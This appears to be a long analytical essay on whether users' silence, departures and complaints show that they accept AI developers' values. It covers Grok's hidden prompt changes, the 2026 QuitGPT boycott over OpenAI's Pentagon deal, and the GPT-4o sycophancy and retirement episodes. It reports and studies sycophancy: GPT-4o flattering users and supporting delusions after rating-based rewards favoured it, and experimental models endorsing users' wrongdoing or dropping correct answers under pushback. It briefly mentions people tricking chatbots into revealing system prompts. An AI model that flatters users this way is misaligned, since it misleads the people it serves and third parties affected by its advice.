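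The usual reply is that citizens elect the representatives who make laws, bills are debated in the open, and anyone whom a law harms can go to court. Abiri makes a similar argument about AI, that people will recognise its rules as rightful only if the rules come from institutions they already treat as authoritative, the reasons are in a form they can follow, and they can challenge the result before someone impartial. A user whose chatbot refuses to discuss an election has no representative who voted on the refusal and no judge to hear her complaint.

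This reply explains why a law can bind people who have never read it, but it doesn't show that they accept it. Elections and courts make it less risky for a driver not to know the parking by-laws, because people who answer to her have read them and she can appeal if the council fines her unfairly. She may accept the council's right to make by-laws, but parking legally isn't evidence that she approves of the by-laws themselves. The comparison with law therefore shows that rules can be legitimate without everyone reading them, but a user's silence still isn't evidence that she accepts a developer's rules.

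The law is also easier to know in outline than a system prompt. Most people can guess that theft and fraud are crimes, because these laws follow a morality they already share, but they can't guess whether a chatbot has instructions to distrust newspapers. Legislatures also usually publish changes before they take effect, whereas xAI changed Grok's instructions five times in eleven days, once by accident.

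Like the demand for consent, the reply is weaker for a chatbot people can easily do without, and strongest where the chatbot makes decisions about people who can't go elsewhere. Even then, there are remedies other than public authorship. Abiri accepts that nobody can explain every output of a complex model, and proposes that companies publish stable principles on what their systems will and won't do, give plain reasons for decisions with serious consequences, and let people contest those decisions. xAI's file partly met the first proposal, but it wasn't very stable.

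### Whether journalists can know for everyone else

Most people learn about laws from someone who has read them, and they could learn about AI values the same way. In some respects this worked well in July 2025. By the Tuesday morning, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) had reported that users were noticing a change and that Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI had traced it to Grok's new instructions. The New York Times then measured how far Grok's answers had moved. Its tests were in one way more useful than the prompt itself, because they showed readers how the prompt affected the answers.

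Ordinary users can also uncover hidden changes to a chatbot. According to PolitiFact, X users discovered in February 2025 that someone had manipulated Grok so that it would not name Musk when asked who spread misinformation. Some communities try to trick chatbots into revealing their prompts. The most popular collection of prompts that Neumann and colleagues used had almost 66,000 stars on GitHub, a software site where users star projects that interest them to bookmark them.

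But outsiders can't always tell whether a prompt they have found is genuine or complete. In July, Willison passed on a report that Grok 4 Heavy, a $300-a-month version, was refusing to reveal its prompt. He later added that the refusal might be a display error, and that a prompt it had apparently revealed might have come from a web search, but there was no way to be sure. He could spot the line missing from xAI's file only because xAI had quoted it in its apology. Watchdogs also focus on scandals. Grok's instructions received close attention because it had praised Hitler in public, while a slight bias in how an assistant describes pension plans might go unnoticed for years.

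Even perfect reporting would inform only the people who saw it, and each of them would still have to decide whether to accept the chatbot's values. The same article about Grok's distrust of the media might drive one reader away and attract another. After xAI fixed Grok, some users complained that the fix had spoiled it and called for "MechaHitler" to come back, though Engadget took them for trolls.

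Publicity can, however, make users' later behaviour more informative. Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 users read an accurate article about a rule they had not known about, and 40% of them leave within a month, compared with 5% of the other 900. The company could still announce that 91.5% of its users had stayed, but the difference suggests that many of the 855 who stayed without reading the article did so because they hadn't heard about the rule. People who read such articles may be unusually quick to take offence, so the company would learn more by telling a random group of users about the rule and comparing them with the rest.

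## The 2026 ChatGPT boycott as market exit

At the end of February 2026, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, hours after the government broke with Anthropic for refusing to drop two limits on military use. Many ChatGPT users heard the news within a day or two, and some deleted the app. Leaving is usually better evidence of rejection than staying is of acceptance, but the headline numbers from that week are easy to misread, and the people who left did not all object to the same thing.

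### Exit, voice and loyalty

Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* describes how firms and other organisations find out that they have got worse. Some customers stop buying (exit), and managers notice the fall in revenue. Exit is quick and private, but it comes without an explanation. Other customers stay and complain (voice), which takes more effort but can tell managers what to fix. Loyalty, meaning attachment to the organisation, makes people slower to leave and gives them a reason to complain first.

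Hirschman argued that exit can repair a firm only if some customers are alert and others are inert. Alert customers notice the decline and leave, which warns the managers. Inert customers keep buying, which gives the firm money to operate while it recovers. If everyone were alert, the firm might collapse before it could react. The fact that inert customers stay doesn't mean they approve of what the firm did.

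Easy exit can also weaken voice. In Hirschman's example, a state school gets worse and the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools. The school loses the people best able to say what is wrong with it and has little financial reason to improve. The same could happen to a chatbot company. Suppose 300 of its 1,000 users object to a new rule and 100 of those leave. A survey of the remaining 900 would then find 200 objectors, or 22% instead of 30%, so the rule would seem to have become more popular even though nobody had changed their mind.

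Competition doesn't always help, because rivals may just exchange unhappy customers. If chatbots A and B each lose 50 annoyed users a month to the other, neither company's user count falls. Hirschman thought customers might sometimes do better under a monopoly, since they would have to complain instead of switching.

In most of his examples, such as a slower train, people agree about what counts as worse. AI values are different because the refusal that drives one user away may be why another joins. Exit can then sort people among developers without showing any developer that its rules are mistaken.

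### From political donations to the Pentagon

QuitGPT started in early February 2026 as a protest against political donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Each had given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports President Trump. Everything-PR, a public-relations trade site, dates the gifts to 12 September 2025 and notes that OpenAI regards its executives' donations as personal. In a text reposted online as *QuitGPT*, the campaign also objected that the immigration agency ICE used OpenAI technology for recruitment. It urged people to cancel their subscriptions, delete the app and switch to Gemini, Claude or an open-source chatbot.

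The Pentagon dispute was at first separate from the boycott. Anthropic had a defence contract worth up to $200 million, and Claude had been running on classified networks since 2024. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion. Anthropic refused on the 26th. It wanted exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis written for Congress, quotes the company's reasons. Anthropic considered current models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and held that mass surveillance of Americans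 violates fundamental rights.

On Friday 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hours later, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. It published the main terms on Saturday 28 February, the day the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Claude also reached first place in Apple's US App Store that day. On Monday 2 March, OpenAI announced stricter wording on surveillance.

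### What a 295% rise means

Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% between Friday and Saturday, to 3.95 times Friday's number. The figure comes from Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app use. Lee does not give Friday's number, so readers cannot convert the increase into a share of users.

ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI's defense partnership sparks backlash* puts ChatGPT's daily mobile users at 250.5 million worldwide. To show how much depends on the base, we can assume that a fifth of them, about 50 million, were in the United States and that Friday was a normal day. Lee also reports that uninstalls from 28 February to 3 March averaged 200% above the previous 30 days, or three times the usual number.

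| Assumed share of users who uninstall on a normal day | Uninstalls on a normal day | Uninstalls on 28 February | Extra uninstalls over four days | Extra as a share of 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 10,000 | 39,500 | 80,000 | 0.16% |
| 0.1% | 50,000 | 197,500 | 400,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.5% | 250,000 | 987,500 | 2,000,000 | 4% |

The same 295% could reflect a trivial loss or a serious one. Lee's other figures point towards a small loss, like those in the upper rows. ChatGPT's daily American users were only about 2% below the previous week's level, and its daily users worldwide rose 3% on the Monday. Its daily American users fell 13% on the Saturday, but people may use ChatGPT less at weekends.

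The percentage is more useful for judging why people left that day. If 100 people would have deleted the app anyway and 395 did, then 295 of the 395, or about three in four, left because of something that happened around then. This proportion is the same whatever the usual number of uninstalls. So a person who uninstalled ChatGPT on 28 February probably did so in reaction to the news, whereas someone who uninstalled it in January might have had an unrelated reason, such as needing space on their phone.

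Lee contrasts the 295% jump in uninstalls with an average daily change of 9% over the previous month. Uninstalls can't have grown steadily by 9% a day, because that would have multiplied them thirteenfold in a month. An average of daily percentage changes can be positive without any overall growth, so the 9% doesn't show that the jump sped up an existing trend. For example, if uninstalls go from 100 to 150 and back to 100, the changes are +50% and −33%, which average about +8%.

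One-star reviews rose by an even larger percentage, 775% on the Saturday, but that took only a few hundred reviews. They then doubled on the Sunday and rose another 480% on the Monday, to just over 5,000. Working backwards from that figure gives roughly 860 on Sunday, 430 on Saturday and 50 on Friday.

### First place in the App Store

An App Store ranking reflects recent downloads, so a small app can top it while a much larger one keeps nearly all its users. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) concluded from the rush to Claude that "consumers have already spoken", but ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's. Claude overtook ChatGPT in total American downloads for the first time on 2 March. ChatGPT's own downloads rose 14% on the Friday, then fell 13% on the Saturday and 5% on the Sunday, which left them only about 6% below Thursday's level.

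Claude had also been climbing before the dispute peaked. Lee reports that it ranked 124th on 28 January. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, reports that it ranked 42nd before Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements and has been in the top ten ever since. That is hard to reconcile with Lee's report that it rose more than 20 places in the last week of February. Whichever account is right, the advertisements, which mocked OpenAI for putting adverts in ChatGPT, may have attracted some of the new users.

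The attack on Iran makes Saturday's figures harder to interpret. Someone who deleted ChatGPT that day might have objected to the contract's terms, to the war, or to any company partnering with the Pentagon on the day it started a war. General hostility to AI seems an unlikely explanation, because Claude's American downloads rose 51% on Saturday and Gemini's rose too. Claude's had already risen 37% on Friday, before the attack, so the war can't explain all of the movement towards Anthropic, though it may well have increased the movement away from OpenAI.

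### What the campaign counted

QuitGPT's self-reported numbers grew faster than anyone could verify them. In February, TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reported 17,000 pledges from people who said they had cancelled or would cancel. Dagens' *'GoodbyeGPT' campaign claims 700,000 users are abandoning ChatGPT* then reported the 700,000 figure, also unverified. By early March the claimed total was 2.5 million.

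According to KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026), that total includes people who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app, or shared news of the boycott on social media. Someone who shared a post but never had a ChatGPT account counts as much as someone who gave up a tool they used every day. Even if all 2.5 million had been weekly users who left, they would have made up less than 0.3% of the 900 million weekly users OpenAI then claimed.

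The organisers later told the nonprofit Psst.org, in an interview published as *Raving Against the Machine*, that 4.5 million people had joined through social media and the petition, and that the campaign had directly caused more than 200,000 subscription cancellations. That is about one cancellation for every 22 people who joined. The article's introduction, however, credits the campaign with getting over four million people to cancel. The organisers also said uninstalls rose by almost 600%, twice Sensor Tower's figure for 28 February. Psst.org had not verified any of these claims.

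Signing a pledge takes almost no effort, so people who mildly dislike OpenAI will sign as well as people who are appalled by it. A subscriber who cancels gives something up every time she would have used the product. The figure of 200,000 cancellations, if accurate, is therefore the most informative one from the campaign.

### The months that followed

ChatGPT uninstalls stayed high through April. They were up 413% year over year in March and 132% in April, according to Sensor Tower data published by The Verge and reported in Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026).

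These comparisons also have to account for growth in ChatGPT's users, because more users delete more apps. Bonifield, in *ChatGPT growth slows as uninstalls surge ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*, reports that monthly users grew 168%. If that applies to April, when uninstalls rose 132%, ChatGPT had 2.68 times as many users and 2.32 times as many uninstalls as a year earlier, so the average user was about 13% less likely to delete the app. If the number of users had grown by only 80%, the average user would have been 29% more likely to delete it. Either way, most of April's rise reflects user growth rather than the boycott. But March's fivefold increase is too large for user growth to explain under either assumption.

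ChatGPT kept growing, reaching 1.2 billion weekly users by late September. OpenAI had reached a billion later than it hoped, but its deadline was the end of 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal, before QuitGPT existed. Claude also grew. In the April figures reported by Shopifreaks, its downloads were up 1,000% from a year earlier, compared with 14% for ChatGPT.

Download figures don't show who stayed, but a June survey gives some idea of where the market had settled. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants, recruited online and weighted to resemble AI users in general. In the previous month, 34% had used Claude, but only 7% did most of their tasks with it. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% and Gemini for 25%. The survey had no earlier round for comparison, so we can't tell how much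 of Claude's 7% dates from the boycott. The uninstall figures don't track individuals, so someone who deleted ChatGPT on 28 February and reinstalled it a week later counts as a departure and then as a download.

Too few people objected to the Pentagon deal and were willing to act on their objection for ChatGPT's overall growth to stop, but that growth isn't evidence that users approved of the deal.

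### What the people who left were rejecting

The QuitGPT boycott was about Brockman's donations, OpenAI's choice of customers, and whether the model must refuse to direct weapons. Only the last is a question of AI values, and we can't tell from an uninstall which of the three mattered to the person who left. ChatGPT gave its ordinary users the same sort of answers on 28 February as it had the day before, so a user could delete it over OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon without objecting to anything it refused or favoured in her own conversations.

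OpenAI claimed to share Anthropic's values on the two disputed uses. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists both uses, mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, as red lines, along with high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The companies differed over how to enforce these limits. Anthropic wanted explicit exceptions in the contract. OpenAI's contract allowed "all lawful purposes" but barred the system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy required human control. OpenAI otherwise relied on running the models on its own cloud, with its own safety software and security-cleared staff.

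A well-informed user who opposed autonomous weapons could therefore have left ChatGPT because she thought a clause tied to existing law was too weak, or stayed because she trusted technical controls more than a contractual ban that a general could ignore. Leaving would have shown that she distrusted OpenAI's safeguards, not that she rejected its red lines.

The alternatives were also less different than many people probably supposed, and anyone who wanted to avoid military suppliers had few well-known assistants to choose from. By 1 May, according to Harris and Cho, the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on classified systems. Users who had followed the campaign's advice and switched to Gemini were therefore using another Pentagon supplier's product. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had refused two uses but was otherwise willing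 to serve the military. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a reprint of a BBC report from October, says American forces were still using Claude in operations against Iran.

Some critics prefer to leave the whole market. In September, Marcus (2026) called for a public boycott of generative AI in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, arguing that developers were taking irreversible risks without the public's consent. A boycott of this kind avoids the problem of customers moving between rivals, but it is even weaker evidence about any one developer's rules. It is also harder to carry out because, as KESQ's *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026) points out, AI already runs inside search engines, email, banking and maps.

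### Whether leaving changed anything

OpenAI changed its contract with the Pentagon. The wording it announced on 2 March barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data the government buys from companies. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Altman later called the original deal "opportunistic and sloppy".

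The uninstalls may have made OpenAI listen, but they couldn't have shown it that the contract needed a sentence about purchased data. That took critics who had read the terms and said what was wrong with them. The Intercept (2026) reports that the changes followed widespread criticism of the contract's vagueness, and that the company's shifting explanations raised further doubts. OpenAI says that the Pentagon had shared its commitment all along and that the new language only made this explicit.

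Hirschman placed boycotts on the border between exit and voice, since people who boycott leave for a stated reason and promise to come back. QuitGPT fits this description because its organisers said they would stop once OpenAI's executives ended their donations to Trump and to technology super PACs, and the company refused to allow mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. Hirschman later saw exit and voice reinforce each other in East Germany in 1989, where mass emigration encouraged people who wanted to stay to demonstrate. A boycott with published demands similarly avoids much of the loss of voice that he feared when people leave silently. But people who join for other reasons are still counted as supporting every demand.

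### The Pentagon's exit from Claude

The Pentagon also left over a chatbot's limits, but it wanted fewer of them. On 5 October, it told the BBC it had stopped using Anthropic's products. In November, Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, explained on television that "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which are broader restrictions than the two exceptions Anthropic describes.

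The Pentagon's exit passes three of the four tests better than any consumer's did. The department left over the limits themselves, had negotiated over their wording, and could buy from OpenAI, Google or xAI instead. According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon held that a vendor must not restrict lawful military use, while Amodei replied that the exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions.

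The case fails on coverage because a few senior officials decided for the whole department, while some of the people doing the work regarded Claude as critical for sorting through large quantities of information. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reported that Hegseth also ordered defence contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic. A contractor that dropped Claude to keep its Pentagon work had not rejected Claude's values. The courts have since disagreed about the government's powers. In August a judge in California blocked one of the two supply chain risk designations as retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, and in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

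The two exits also show that if companies learn about their values from customers leaving, they will learn most from the largest buyers. Anthropic's contract was worth up to $200 million, as much as 833,000 people paying $20 a month for a year. At that price, QuitGPT's estimated 200,000 cancellations would come to $48 million a year. One department could therefore take away about four times as much revenue as all the cancelling subscribers together, and a free user who left would take away no subscription revenue.

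### What it costs to leave

The Pentagon needed more than seven months to stop using Claude after announcing that it would. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reported that engineers could swap one model for another in minutes, but that retraining the people who relied on Claude would take much longer. Users warned that replacing Claude could take 18 months, according to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026). Claude was part of Maven, the department's main system for organising intelligence, and the BBC's sources said staff used it throughout the dispute. For months, the Pentagon's leaders publicly condemned Claude's limits while their department used it in a war, and a usage count would not have distinguished this use from that of satisfied customers.

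Most individuals can leave far more easily. They can export their old conversations from ChatGPT, and Anthropic had recently released a feature for importing what another chatbot has stored about the user. Zou notes that saved preferences, files and conversation history still make switching harder the longer someone stays with one assistant.

Zou's survey also helps to show when a difference in values is enough to make switching worthwhile. Each respondent chose six times between imaginary plans that varied in price, human review of conversations, use of conversations for training, and sponsored content in answers. Zou estimated from these choices that users would pay $11.20 a month to avoid human review, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. Sponsored answers come closest to an AI value, since they concern what the assistant favours.

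Suppose a user values her time at $20 an hour and needs five hours to move to an equally good assistant without sponsored answers. The move costs her $100 in time, and she breaks even after about 15 months. If an import tool cuts the work to one hour, she breaks even in just over three months. But if the rival is also less capable, by an amount she values at $4 a month, she needs eight months to break even, even with the tool. In any of these cases, she may reasonably stay if she expects the companies to change their rules before she would break even.

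Dissatisfied users often don't have to choose one assistant. Four in five of Zou's respondents had tried a second assistant, and 43% deliberately used different assistants for different tasks. Someone who moves her political questions to Claude but keeps ChatGPT for recipes still counts as a weekly ChatGPT user and doesn't appear among the uninstalls. Such partial exits could reveal more about values than complete ones, because people can move just the tasks where the values matter to them. Companies can see how their own users' questions change, but not where the missing questions went.

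Even when people clearly prefer one company to another, they often don't switch. Of the 592 respondents who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trustworthiness, 59%, or about 350 people, put Claude higher. Only about 140 people in the whole sample used Claude as their main assistant, so at least 200 or so must have trusted Claude more than ChatGPT but mainly used something else. Trusting a provider is not the same as accepting its model's rules, and Zou, who works at Profound, can't tell from one survey whether using Claude makes people trust it or the other way round. But if so many people don't switch to an assistant they rate more highly, the number who leave over values is likely to understate how many object to them.

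For people who use an assistant through an employer or a university, leaving is a collective decision. QuitGPT's organisers say a supporter at the University of Edinburgh gathered 500 signatures asking the university to cancel a contract worth over a million dollars a year. Each signatory could delete ChatGPT from their own phone, but they would have to complain together to get the university to leave.

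## Complaints about GPT-4o's flattery and its removal

Complaints are more informative than deleted apps because people who complain usually explain what they object to. OpenAI's GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025, drew two opposing sets of complaints. In April 2025, users objected that an update had made it flatter them, and OpenAI withdrew the update. In August, users objected when OpenAI removed GPT-4o itself, which many of them loved for its warmth, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. If each outcry had represented public opinion, the public would have changed its mind in under four months.

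### How user ratings favoured flattery

OpenAI released the GPT-4o update on 24 and 25 April. ChatGPT began to praise almost any idea, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that it supported delusions and destructive plans. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, meaning that a model agrees with users or flatters them when it should be candid. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company scores a model's answers during training with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety, fit with the Model Spec and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together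 weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose a candid answer about a weak business plan scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, 0.82 to 0.66. If they make up half, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70. Training would then make flattery more common without anyone at the company choosing it or any user asking for it.

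Before the release, OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing ratings, choices between answers and patterns of use. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and released the model based on the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

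The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so users' ratings had helped to approve behaviour that OpenAI's published rules opposed. Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who found it concerning that the company had deployed a model with "different goals than they want for it". The users who complained in April were in effect asking OpenAI to follow its own rule against flattery, which is some evidence that they agreed with it, though most had presumably not read it.

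A thumbs-up rates one answer. A woman who hears that her novel is brilliant may well press the button. If she learned that the chatbot says much the same to everyone, she might want it to stop, because she could then learn nothing from the praise. She can't discover this from her own conversation. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help detect bad advice that people regret following, but only if they find out that it was bad.

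### Whether people prefer to be flattered

Several experiments have compared flattering chatbots with more candid ones. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In every post chosen, the community had decided that the person had. The models still endorsed the person's actions in 51% of cases on average.

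They then ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In one, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. Those who got a sycophantic chatbot were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right than those who got a candid one, and about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Across the experiments, people still rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. The 2025 preprint of the same title reports regression estimates of a 0.51-point rise on the rating scale in willingness to return and a 1.08-point rise in people's belief that they were right.

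If a chatbot persuades a man not to apologise to his sister after a quarrel, his five-star rating counts towards the next version of the model, but his sister doesn't get to rate the advice. Ratings therefore fail the coverage test whenever the advice concerns someone other than the user.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports another experiment, in which 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the third expected if all three were equally popular. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best. They were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice, and people who chose the challenging chatbot were more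 likely to praise its objectivity. A developer that gave everyone the sycophantic chatbot would therefore be giving 45.4% of these people one they had not chosen.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, studied how people react to sycophantic AI. They used system prompts to create objective, mildly sycophantic and strongly sycophantic versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and left a fourth version without any such prompt. In one study, 200 people each discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions. In the other, 198 people each got feedback from one version on emails they had written.

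| Version | Agreed with the user's stated view | Accuracy when a user kept pushing a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| No added prompt | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% |

These figures come from standard tests of the model, not from the participants' conversations. Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the version with no added prompt. But they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the version with no added prompt. Disagreement may therefore lower people's ratings more than extra flattery raises them, at least when the ordinary model already agrees with them most of the time.

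Participants may have been rating the objective version's manners rather than its accuracy. They had little chance to see that it was more reliable, since nobody can check whether a four-day week "should" become standard. An equally candid but more tactful chatbot might have done better, so the result doesn't show that people dislike accuracy. The quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between the versions.

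People say truthfulness is one of the things they most want from AI. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which respondents mentioned it more often than any other value. People's ratings of chatbots may not reflect the values they hold. A defender of revealed preference would answer that the ratings are better evidence of what people want than the survey is. To test this, researchers could wait until Cheng's participants had rated the chatbot, tell them that impartial readers had thought them in the wrong in the same quarrel, and then ask which chatbot they wanted next time. If most still chose the flattering one, the defender would have a good case. In the experiments with invented quarrels, which used cases from the Reddit forum, Cheng and colleagues did not tell participants the forum's verdict.

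### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users without warning. Some people lost a tool they had built their work around. Willison noted that GPT-5 picked the underlying model automatically, which made its answers less predictable for experienced users. Others felt they had lost a friend. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, whose author said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. OpenAI restored the model within days. Sam Altman wrote that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on for their work had been "a mistake".

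OpenAI said that GPT-5 was less sycophantic, so some of the August protesters may have been missing what others had complained about in April. The two protests are still compatible, because OpenAI had already withdrawn the April update and a user could dislike gushing praise but enjoy a friendly tone. Different people may also have protested each time, and neither of the main studies of the August campaign tracked users back to April.

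*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. Two researchers read all 1,482 English-language posts that X returned for 6–14 August, which came from 381 accounts. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes, and 6% did both. One user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". People who felt this way rarely talked about switching to another company's model, which Lai attributes partly to their belief that the companion existed only in GPT-4o.

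Lai also asked why private grief became a public campaign. Language about rights, such as consent or a say in decisions, appeared in 27.7% of posts that mentioned losing a choice and 14.9% of other posts. Language about grief and betrayal was not significantly more common in posts that mentioned losing a choice. Among posts with words like "forced" or "imposed", 51.6% also contained language about rights.

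There were only 31 posts of that last kind, so the 51.6% comes from 16 posts. Lai treats it as suggestive and doesn't claim that losing a choice caused the demands for rights. The published rates also imply that, in about 210 of the roughly 232 posts about rights, Lai's search found no explicit statement that OpenAI had taken a choice away. Some of these posts probably said so in words the search missed, since its word lists were deliberately narrow. Even so, the evidence supports a link between the two complaints better than it supports Lai's stronger conclusion that the loss of choice was a "key catalyst".

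### What the larger study found

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 original posts under the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026, written in 38 languages by 6,270 accounts. Wu excluded posts that made no sense on their own and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to sort the remaining 57,419 by main theme.

| Main theme | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's response and whether to trust it | 15.3% |
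| Experiences with GPT-4o | 14.9% |
| Organising the campaign | 10.9% |
| User rights and AI governance | 9.7% |
| What made GPT-4o distinctive | 9.5% |
| Changes to how the model behaved | 7.9% |
| How OpenAI managed the replacement | 6.7% |
| Alternatives to GPT-4o | 2.3% |
| No clear theme | 22.8% |

These shares are provisional. Wu has so far reported checks only on a different part of the coding, the reasons people gave. Those checks used 200 posts and one human reader, and agreement was moderate to good.

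In Wu's analysis of reasons, 29% of the posts that gave a reason appealed to users' rights or fair treatment. Only two in five posts gave any reason, so these made up about 12% of all posts, close to the 9.7% that had rights and governance as their main theme. The most common reason was trust and an ongoing relationship with the model (37% of posts with a reason), followed by its style and the quality of its answers (31%).

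Part of the campaign was about AI values. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of an emotional or sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had selected. About 5,700 posts, or one in ten, demanded an end to such interventions, including safety mechanisms and limits on behaviour. These complaints are better evidence than almost any usage figure in two respects. The users were objecting to a rule about what the system does, and they knew about the rule because they had noticed the change or read about it.

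Other posts were about who should decide whether to change or remove a model. In 12,748 posts, people demanded that OpenAI explain itself and take responsibility, and in 11,613 they demanded continued access to GPT-4o. Someone could accept GPT-4o's values and still deny that OpenAI was entitled to change them without asking.

### Whose complaints these were

Both studies found posts by searching for a hashtag in favour of keeping GPT-4o. They can show what the campaigners wanted but not what share of users agreed, because people who preferred GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag.

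A few accounts also wrote a large share of the posts in Lai's sample. The ten most active wrote 28% of them, and one account wrote 79 posts, while more than half of the accounts posted only once. Counting accounts instead of posts would help, but people with strong feelings would still be overrepresented because they are more likely to post at all.

Suppose that 9,000 of a chatbot's 10,000 users mildly prefer a new model and 1,000 are deeply attached to the old one. If one in a thousand of the first group writes a post about it, and one in twenty of the second group writes four, there will be nine posts for the new model and 200 for the old one. The old model would then have the support of 96% of posts and 85% of the people posting (50 out of 59), but only 10% of all users.

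Organised campaigns widen the gap, since members remind one another to post and supply the wording. More than a tenth of the posts in Wu's study were mainly about the campaign itself, for example circulating a petition. GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026) reports that the petition drew more than 20,000 signatures. The number of posts therefore partly measures how well the campaigners organised, though such organising is ordinary political activity and doesn't make the demands insincere.

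Complaints about flattery are biased toward users who notice it, because those who believe it see nothing to complain about. In Cheng's experiments, sycophantic answers made people surer that they were right, so the users whom flattery affected most may have been the least likely to object in April.

The complaints still have value. Wu argues that long-term users know things about a model that a company's tests miss, and the April episode supports this. OpenAI's quantitative tests looked good, while the warnings came from people who had spent time talking to the model. A few detailed complaints can be more useful than millions of ratings for discovering that something is wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how many people mind.

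### What the 0.1% leaves out

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. This figure seemed to show that few people minded losing the model. OpenAI added that its newer models had adjustable warmth and better support for creative work, which GPT-4o's defenders had asked for. Business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in custom chatbots until 3 April, according to a help page from OpenAI (2026).

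Fortune (2026) calculated that 0.1% could be about 100,000 people, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. The same share of the 250.5 million daily mobile users that ContentGrip reported a few weeks later would be about 250,000. If all 6,270 accounts in Wu's study belonged to people still choosing GPT-4o each day, they would make up only about 6% of that group, even on the lower estimate.

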